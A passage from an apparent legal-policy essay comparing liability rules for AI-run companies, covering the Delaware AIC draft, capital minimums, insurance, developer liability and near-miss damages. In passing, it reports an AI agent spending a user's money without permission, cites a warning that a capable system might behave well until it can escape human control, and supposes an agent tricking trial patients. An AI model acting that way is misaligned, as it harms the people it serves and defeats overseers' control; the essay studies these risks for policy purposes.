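A judge might adopt a middle reading, in which the owner owes only the capital that was missing before the accident. If the AIC had $30,000 when the drone crashed, the owner would owe the $20,000 needed to reach the minimum. Legislators should add one sentence to settle the question, because the present text could mean either limited or unlimited liability.

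Even under the harshest reading, victims might not recover much. The sandbox admits only companies and other legal entities, so Ana, Ben and Carla would have to set up an LLC to own their AIC. If that LLC had $10,000, the victims could collect $10,000 of the $350,000, and the LLC's own limited liability would protect Ana, Ben and Carla from the rest of the claim. Applicants must show that they have adequate capital of their own when they apply, but after that only the AIC has to maintain adequate capital.

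Another section requires the AIC to reimburse its owner for most costs of being sued in that role. An owner who had to pay victims could therefore become a creditor of the AIC and compete with them for its remaining assets.

According to Jenkins (2026) in *Alternative Entities*, the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would really give owners the protection they want. The top-up duty is one reason to share her doubt. Another is that people outside Delaware may sue in other states. The draft applies Delaware law to the owner's liability, but another state's courts may not accept that when the accident happened on their roads. Until 1931, California applied its own shareholder liability to companies from other states, and the US Supreme Court allowed it. Jenkins objects more simply that he can't see why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet.

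### Contract partners and strangers

Most of the protection in both bills is for people who choose to deal with the company.

| Protection | People who deal with the company | Strangers it injures |
|---|---|---|
| "Automatizada" or "AIC" in the name | Can refuse to deal, or ask for a guarantee | No help before the accident |
| Delaware's disclosures | Learn of the liability shield, the end date of the trial and where to complain | Receive nothing |
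| Delaware's capital rules | Can claim against the money | Can claim too, but share it with all the other creditors |
| Argentina's human administrator | Can sue if the administrator was at fault | Can sue on the same terms |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Neither bill requires it | Neither bill requires it |

Putting "Automatizada" in a company's name works like the word "Limited" in the British Act of 1855. It gives lenders fair warning, but a pedestrian hit by a falling drone won't have seen the company's name beforehand.

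Delaware's draft protects contract partners unusually carefully. An AIC may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity that does business with it. An individual is not an entity, so read literally, the draft keeps ordinary consumers out of the trial. The committee must also be satisfied that the applicant's plan protects counterparties if the test fails. Applicants have to describe the risks to everyone else, but the draft sets no matching standard for protecting them. Officials can suspend an AIC that is harming Delaware's residents, but the suspension may come too late to protect the first residents harmed.

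The Delaware draft does help strangers in one way, by making it easier to win against an AIC. It presumes that an AI agent intended what it did and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the company knows whatever its agent can work out from its training. Someone suing for deceit would therefore not have to prove what was going on inside a model, which solves a problem that Kanojia wanted to solve for directors. The presumptions don't give the company any more money to pay a judgment.

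### California and Congress

Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. The law doesn't change limited liability. If the drone company is sued, it can't blame its agents, but the victims can collect only its $100,000. To get more, they would still have to sue Ana for her own carelessness.

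In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The drone's victims could then sue the company that built the model, which probably has far more money than Ana, Ben and Carla. Developer liability would also suit a case where one flaw makes a thousand AI-run companies fail together, because the developer may be the only business connected to all of them.

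## Which liability rule best controls rare, very large harms?

Delaware's drafters rely on the company's capital, Argentina's government now wants a named responsible person, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers pay. We can compare these and other approaches using the earlier example of a company worth $1 million that has a 0.1% chance each year of doing $100 million of damage to strangers. A precaution costing $10,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.05%.

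The precaution is worth $50,000 a year to society, but to the people who decide whether to buy it, it is worth 0.05% of what an accident would cost them. They will therefore buy it only if that cost is at least $20 million.

The comparison assumes that:

- the people who decide know the odds and care only about money
- the law makes them pay for harm even if nobody was careless
- victims can find whoever owes them money, and courts award the full amount
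- the company has no debts

The last column of the table keeps the same odds but raises the harm to $100 billion.

| Rule | Assumption | Yearly worth of the precaution to whoever decides, $100 million harm | The same, $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full limited liability | The company has $1 million | $500 | $500 |
| Capital minimum | The law requires $10 million | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Double liability | Owners can pay a second $1 million | $1,000 | $1,000 |
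| Pro rata unlimited liability for harm to strangers | 10,000 equal owners have $200,000 each outside the company | $50,000 | About $1 million |
| Compulsory insurance | $50 million of cover, priced by risk | About $25,000 | About $25,000 |
| Liability of the controlling owner | The owner has $30 million outside the company | $15,500 | $15,500 |
| Liability of the AI's developer | The developer has $500 billion | $50,000 | $50 million |
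| Damages for near misses | The company has a $50,000 accident one year in five | About $50,000 | $500 |
| *Worth to society* | | *$50,000* | *$50 million* |

### Rules that stop at or near the company's own money

Limited liability is the easiest rule for investors, and nobody needs to evade it. LoPucki points out that no general American law requires a company to hold minimum capital or buy liability insurance, and so calls liability for wrongful harm "optional" for owners.

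A capital minimum removes some of that choice. The money is there when victims need it, as long as the owners can't take it out first. But the minimum would have to be $20 million to make this company buy the precaution. If the business needs only $1 million, the owners have to keep the other $19 million in safe investments. If that costs them 3 percentage points of return, they give up $570,000 a year to guard against harm that averages $100,000. Many businesses that do more good than harm would never start.

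Hansmann and Kraakman add that no single legal minimum suits every industry, and that regulators will tend to set the minimum with the smallest and safest firms in mind. They cite New York taxi companies that insured each cab for the legal minimum, a small fraction of the cost of a serious accident.

Double liability is cheaper for owners, because they keep the second $1 million until something goes wrong. It makes the precaution worth $1,000 to them if they can pay in full, and $760 if they pay only 52% of the second $1 million, the share that receivers collected from the shareholders of failed national banks. The rule suited banks, whose losses were seldom many times their capital, but a second payment covers little of a harm that is 100 times the company's capital.

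### Making every owner pay

Under pro rata unlimited liability, the precaution is worth the full $50,000 to the owners only if they can pay $99 million between them. Ten thousand people with $100 of shares each would owe $9,900 apiece, which most could pay. But a company worth $1 million is more likely to have three owners. If they have $3 million between them outside the company, the precaution is worth $2,000 to them.

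Very small shareholdings cause the opposite problem. If a million people each held $1 of shares, each would owe $99, less than it costs to sue them. Hansmann and Kraakman think insurers might sell small shareholders cover for their whole portfolios, so that a court could collect from a few insurers. They also point out that British drivers already had to buy unlimited cover for injuries to other people.

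Another doubt is whether shareholders who never meet the managers can make them careful. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that this would also be a reason not to make the company pay at all, since its shareholders bear that loss too. Suppose a company with $2 billion does $3 billion of damage. If its shareholders had too little control to be charged for the last $1 billion, they also had too little control to lose the first $2 billion. The doubt hardly applies to a company with three owners and no human managers, because the owners choose the agents' instructions.

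The effect of pro rata liability on investment is disputed. *Limited liability and shares' pricing*, a theoretical paper that uses a standard model of share prices, concludes that pro rata liability has the same advantages for pricing and trading as limited liability. The thin trading in California shares before 1931 suggests that real investors may be more wary of pro rata liability than the model assumes.

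The legal scholar Joseph Grundfest accepted the policy case for argument's sake and attacked the enforcement. In *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (Grundfest, 1992) he argued that the shares of dangerous companies would end up with people whom no court could make pay. Hansmann and Kraakman count four ways this could happen:

- A company could issue very few shares and raise the rest of its money from convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. Only the few shareholders would be liable, and they might have nothing.
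- An investment bank could set up a fund that owned only the risky shares, and raise the money for it by selling debt and options. Nobody would own shares in the fund.
- Small shareholders might owe too little to be worth pursuing.
- Foreign shareholders might live where courts refuse to enforce the bill.

Hansmann and Kraakman answer each point in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (1992). They argue that courts could treat the convertible bonds as shares and divide the fund's liability among its investors in proportion to what each invested. Replacing even 90% of a big company's shares might save nothing if thousands of solvent shareholders remained. Congress could put all the claims in one court and make shareholders pay the cost of collecting from them.

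They admit that foreign shareholders are the hardest case. In risky industries they would require, for example, that at least 60% of shareholders be people or institutions that American courts can reach, unless the company was very heavily insured. They chose 60% arbitrarily.

These answers are fairly convincing for big listed companies, but less so for companies run by AI agents. The simplest evasion is for a risk-taker with little to lose to take over a dangerous business. Hansmann and Kraakman expected this to be rare, because it takes capital and management skill as well as a taste for risk. But an AI-run company may need very little capital, and the agents supply the management, so a taste for risk might be enough.

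Another objection is that one American state could not adopt the rule alone. Janet Cooper Alexander argued in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens* (1992) that courts would apply the law of the state where the company had registered, and could not constitutionally summon shareholders from all over the country.

Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a chemical plant in Illinois, owned by a Delaware subsidiary with $20 million, that does $10 billion of damage. Illinois has adopted pro rata liability, but on their reading of Alexander's argument, the victims would get only $20 million. They reply, in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* (1992), that the Supreme Court let California enforce its rule against an out-of-state shareholder whose company's charter said that shareholders would owe nothing. They concede that the law is unsettled. Both sides agree that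 a federal statute would work, and Alexander describes one, so her objection is about who should pass the law.

### Making the people in control pay

Many AI-run companies will probably have one owner or a few, so a rule that made only the people in control liable would cover nearly everyone a pro rata rule would, and it would leave passive investors alone. LoPucki's proposal builds on one Nina Mendelson made in 2002. To answer Grundfest's point about foreigners, he would require controllers anywhere in the world to accept the authority of American courts, and would bar those who don't pay from doing business in the United States.

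The effect of this rule depends on the controlling owner's wealth. If the owner has $30 million outside the company, the precaution is worth $15,500 and the company buys it. If the owner has $5 million, the precaution is worth $3,000 and the company doesn't buy it.

The answer also depends on whom the law holds liable. Hansmann and Kraakman warn that if parent companies became liable for majority-owned subsidiaries, a parent would keep 49% and control the subsidiary anyway. LoPucki would reduce this problem by covering people who control a company by means other than shares. But in a DAO with 1,000 equal members, perhaps nobody has control. A statute could fill that gap by treating whoever writes or can change the agents' instructions as the controller.

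Some proposals put a company or a hired person in this position. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes that AI systems run operating companies under a holding company that humans control and that carries the final liability. If the holding company has $10 million, the precaution is worth $5,500. The humans behind the holding company still have limited liability, so a thinly funded holding company adds almost no incentive to take the precaution.

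Argentina's "responsible person" could have the same weakness. Hansmann and Kraakman think that managers who had to pay for all the harm would insist on excessive safety or, more likely, resign. The ones who stayed might be people with no savings who wanted very high salaries. A company that needs a human only to fill a legal post could hire such a person.

### Making an insurer pay

Compulsory insurance doesn't depend on how rich the owners are. At a fair price, $50 million of cover costs this company $50,000 a year. An insurer that can check for the precaution will cut the premium by $25,000 if the company takes it, so the company will. The precaution also reduces the expected loss on the company's own $1 million by $500. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and that $500 is the company's only incentive to take the precaution.

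The cost of insurance would drive some companies out of business. In this example that is a good thing, because a company that can't afford a $50,000 premium earns less than the $100,000 of harm it does in an average year.

A company could let its insurance policy lapse after registering, or operate from a country that requires no cover. For tankers, the Coast Guard can enforce the requirement by turning away ships without proof of cover. Payment firms and cloud providers might enforce it for AI-run companies if the law required them to refuse customers without such proof.

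Legislators would also have to choose the amount of cover. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, suggests in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that it should rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. That would give regulators something to measure, as they count reactors or gross tons. A developer that underrates the danger would also have to persuade a more cautious insurer. But the risk also depends on how a model is used, because the same model can run a card shop or a chemical plant.

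The insurance market also limits how much coverage a company can buy. In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said he understood that liability policies reach about $10 billion. That is far more than the $50 million in the example, but insurers might offer a small AI-run company much less than $10 billion.

### Making the developer pay

The largest developers could easily pay $100 million, so the precaution is worth the full $50,000 to them. This helps only if the developer can take the precaution. A developer can train a model not to send fake invoices, but it can't stop an owner from telling the agents to ignore complaints.

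If the flaw is in the model, each company using it adds $100,000 a year to the developer's expected liability, so the developer would have to charge each company that much more. Companies whose work was not worth the higher price would stop. This is the right result, and it doesn't require anyone to inspect the companies.

American law doesn't clearly work this way. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios in August 2026 (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely to make AI developers pay without proof of negligence, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Under a negligence rule, the precaution would be worth $100,000 a year to the developer if victims could always prove that it was reasonable and missing, because taking it would remove the whole liability. If victims had only a 1 in 20 chance of proving this, the precaution would be worth $5,000 a year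 and the developer wouldn't take it.

Victims may struggle to prove their case. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) reports that makers of self-driving cars escaped liability in most cases until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla liable for a crash involving its Autopilot system. It also describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against this. It could be hard to show that a company with such safeguards was careless. But the law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside a model. If a driverless car runs a red light, they can infer that something was wrong with it. New European product-liability rules, due to take effect in December 2026, should also make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

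Victims can collect damages more easily when several businesses are liable for the same harm. Weil told Filan that if one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, the victim could potentially sue all three, and in most American states could collect the full amount from any one of them.

An owner who doesn't want to pay the developer's higher price could most easily avoid it by switching to an open model, which anyone can download and run. That model's developer may be abroad or have earned nothing from it.

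Haykel also discusses giving developers immunity in return for audits and disclosure. Under that bargain, a developer would gain nothing from the precaution unless the auditors required it. Another option is a fund that pays victims regardless of fault. It would pay them quickly, but it would encourage care only if each company's contribution depended on its risk.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal is to make developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. If an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In his example, an AI agent running a drug trial tricks patients into taking part, and some fall ill and sue. If deploying the system had also created a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a total of one millionth of the value of avoiding extinction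 across all such cases.

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages in one case:

*S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)*

- *N* is the expected harm that nobody could ever collect for.
- *C<sub>P</sub>* is the harm to this victim, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is all the harm that victims could be expected to collect for.
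- *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how far preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the injuries halves the risk, it is 1. If halving them cuts the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of that measure over all the injuries.

Suppose the $1 million company also has a one in five chance each year of a $50,000 accident of the same kind as the $100 million one. *N* is about $100,000 a year, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is $10,000 a year. After a small accident, the company owes $50,000 for the harm and about $500,000 in punitive damages, which it can pay. The punitive damages average about $100,000 a year. A precaution that halves the risk of the big accident also halves the average punitive damages, so it saves the company about $50,000 a year, which equals the precaution's full value to society.

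No other rule in the table achieves this with a company's own $1 million, but this one works only if near misses are common. If the company has a small accident one year in 100, the formula sets punitive damages at $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. Either amount would bankrupt the company, so the precaution is again worth $500 to the company.

A poor company also has a reason to hide near misses. Weil designed the formula to remove that incentive. If a company halves its small accidents without reducing the larger danger, the damages for each one double, so its average bill doesn't change. But a company with $1 million can't pay more than that. If it cuts its small accidents from one year in five to one year in 20, its average bill falls from $110,000 a year to $50,000, while the chance of a catastrophe stays the same.

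Weil accepts that his scheme would deter little if decision-makers expected few near misses. This is a serious limit, because some of the worst risks might produce none. As he writes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control.

American courts can't easily do this now. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, they have no precedent for charging defendants for harm that didn't happen, and the Constitution limits the ratio of punitive damages to actual harm. Weil thinks legislation is the likelier route.

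Juries would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never occurred. Weil would give them expert evidence from tests of the model's capabilities and tendencies. He argues that their estimates needn't be accurate, as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low. In an article on the LawAI website, he adds that every programme to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of how large that risk is. That is true, but a regulator can correct a rule based on a bad estimate, whereas a company that loses a case because of one may go bankrupt.

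### When the harm is $100 billion

A harm of this size could come from one company, or from 1,000 companies that each do $100 million of damage because they run the same flawed model.

Limited liability, a capital minimum and double liability give a company no extra incentive to prevent the larger accident, because the smaller one already uses up all the money that victims can claim under these rules. A thousand companies with $1 million each could together pay 1% of the bill for the larger accident.

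Pro rata liability fails for companies like these because each of the 10,000 shareholders would owe about $10 million and go bankrupt. The precaution would then be worth about 2% of what it should be to them. Hansmann and Kraakman's pro rata rule still suits a company worth $100 billion, whose shareholders would owe little or nothing beyond their investment.

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the insurance market could provide roughly $20 billion of cover at most. A single small company would have to pay $20 million a year for that much cover, and would close instead. If 1,000 companies had $50 million of cover each, a flaw shared by all of them would produce $50 billion of claims, more than twice what insurers could pay. Requiring every company to insure therefore gives much less protection than the total on the policies suggests.

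A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars can still pay, and it is the only business that can fix a shared flaw for everyone. Near-miss damages also work better against a developer. If each of the 1,000 companies has a small accident one year in 100, the developer would see about ten a year. *N* is now $100 million a year, so damages under the formula are about $10 million per accident, which a rich developer can pay. A precaution that halved the risk would save the developer $50 million a year.

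A developer with $20 billion would value the same precaution at only $10 million a year if it had to pay for the catastrophe but not for near misses. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading AI developers jointly cover any damages that one of them could not pay. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which a formula could estimate from its computing power and AI revenue, much as the US deposit insurer charges banks. If a developer could pay only $40 billion of a $100 billion bill, four equally risky rivals would owe $15 billion each. The developers would therefore have a reason to watch one another, as American reactor owners do.

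No rule that relies on payment afterwards can work if the harm is larger than all the developers' assets, because nobody could cover it. The same is true if the harm leaves no functioning courts, because nobody could enforce payment.

### When safety rules have to come first

Safety rules can deal with this because they penalize companies for lacking a precaution instead of for causing an accident. Suppose inspectors visit a quarter of companies each year and fine any that lack the precaution $50,000. Skipping it then costs a company $12,500 a year on average, more than the $10,000 it would save. A company with $1 million can pay that fine, and the fine is the same whether the accident would do $100 million or $100 billion of damage.

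But regulators have to know what to require. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

For small AI-run companies, two of the four factors favour safety rules, because the companies couldn't pay for a large harm and victims might never trace an agent that no longer exists. Knowledge favours liability, because developers understand their models better than officials do. A liability system costs little until someone is hurt, while inspectors would have to keep up with thousands of companies that owners can create in minutes. Costs therefore favour regulating the few leading developers instead of the companies.

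Officials may also fall behind the technology. A Lawfare article gives the example of a safety audit that applies only to models above a certain size, which would miss smaller models that later became just as dangerous. Weil adds that a developer unsure of its model might do best to wait six months for better ways of checking it. Liability can reward waiting even if no one in government has thought of it.

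Legal scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should lead. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments have proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should lead because it deals directly with harm to outsiders. He doesn't oppose safety rules, but wants any new law to state that following them does not protect a company from being sued.

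Weil has a better case than his opponents, except on harms that nobody can pay for, where theirs is better. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) supports using both liability and regulation. Regulators know too little, and companies may escape paying, so the two together generally do better than either alone.

### A ranking

The table ranks the rules for small AI-run companies that could do about $100 million of harm.

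| Rule, best first | Can victims collect? | Effect on investment | Main way out | Many companies, one model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, up to the cover | Closes companies that can't afford it | Letting the policy lapse, or moving abroad | Claims may exceed what insurers have | History, for small harms |
| Developer liability | Yes, if the developer is rich | Makes AI dearer | Open models | Best fit | Mostly theory |
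| Controlling owner's liability | Depends on the owner | Spares passive investors | Controllers with no money | Weak | History, for banks and pollution |
| Near-miss damages | Yes, if near misses are common | Hard to predict | Hiding small accidents | Good against developers | Theory |
| Pro rata liability | Depends on all the owners | Probably modest | Owners with no money, or abroad | Weak | History for debts, theory for accidents |
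| Capital minimum | Yes, up to the minimum | Expensive | Taking money out early | Weak | Mostly theory |
| Double liability | About half, for banks | Small | Selling early | Very weak | History, for banks |
| Limited liability alone | Only the company's money | Best for investors | None needed | Very weak | History and theory |

Insurance ranks first because a similar requirement in Texas worked on companies with almost nothing to lose. Developer liability creates a stronger incentive in theory and should rank first for flaws in the model itself, but no country has tried it on accidents this large. Whether a capital minimum ranks above double liability depends on the amount legislators choose, and a $1 million minimum would have no effect in this example.

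A combination of rules works better than any single rule. If the company carries $50 million of insurance and its controlling owner must pay the rest from $30 million of other wealth, the precaution is worth $40,500 a year to that owner, about four-fifths of its value to society. The developer could be liable for the last $19 million when its model was at fault. Passive shareholders would keep limited liability, and all owners would keep it against lenders and suppliers who chose to deal with the company.

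The best precedent for combining rules is American hazardous waste disposal. In the 1970s many small firms with little money did this work. A 1976 law led to requirements for minimum assets or insurance, and a 1980 law made owners and operators pay for clean-ups. Courts sometimes extended that liability to parent companies, customers and lenders. Hansmann and Kraakman report that the industry's firms became fewer, larger and better funded. The expensive equipment that regulators also required may have contributed to this change. The *Bestfoods* ruling later narrowed the liability of parent companies.

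For harms of around $100 billion, the order changes. Safety rules come first, including a requirement to get official permission before using any system that could do more damage than its developer could pay for. Developer liability comes second, with a shared fund for what one developer can't cover. Company-level insurance is still useful for smaller accidents and would give inspectors a reason to look at businesses that regulators will never visit.

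The historical evidence for this ranking comes from bank failures, leaking wells and routine pollution, which happened often enough to be counted. Extending the conclusions to an accident that might happen once in 1,000 years relies on Shavell's formula. The formula is simple and probably right about the direction of the effect, but nobody has measured whether owners respond at all to such remote odds.
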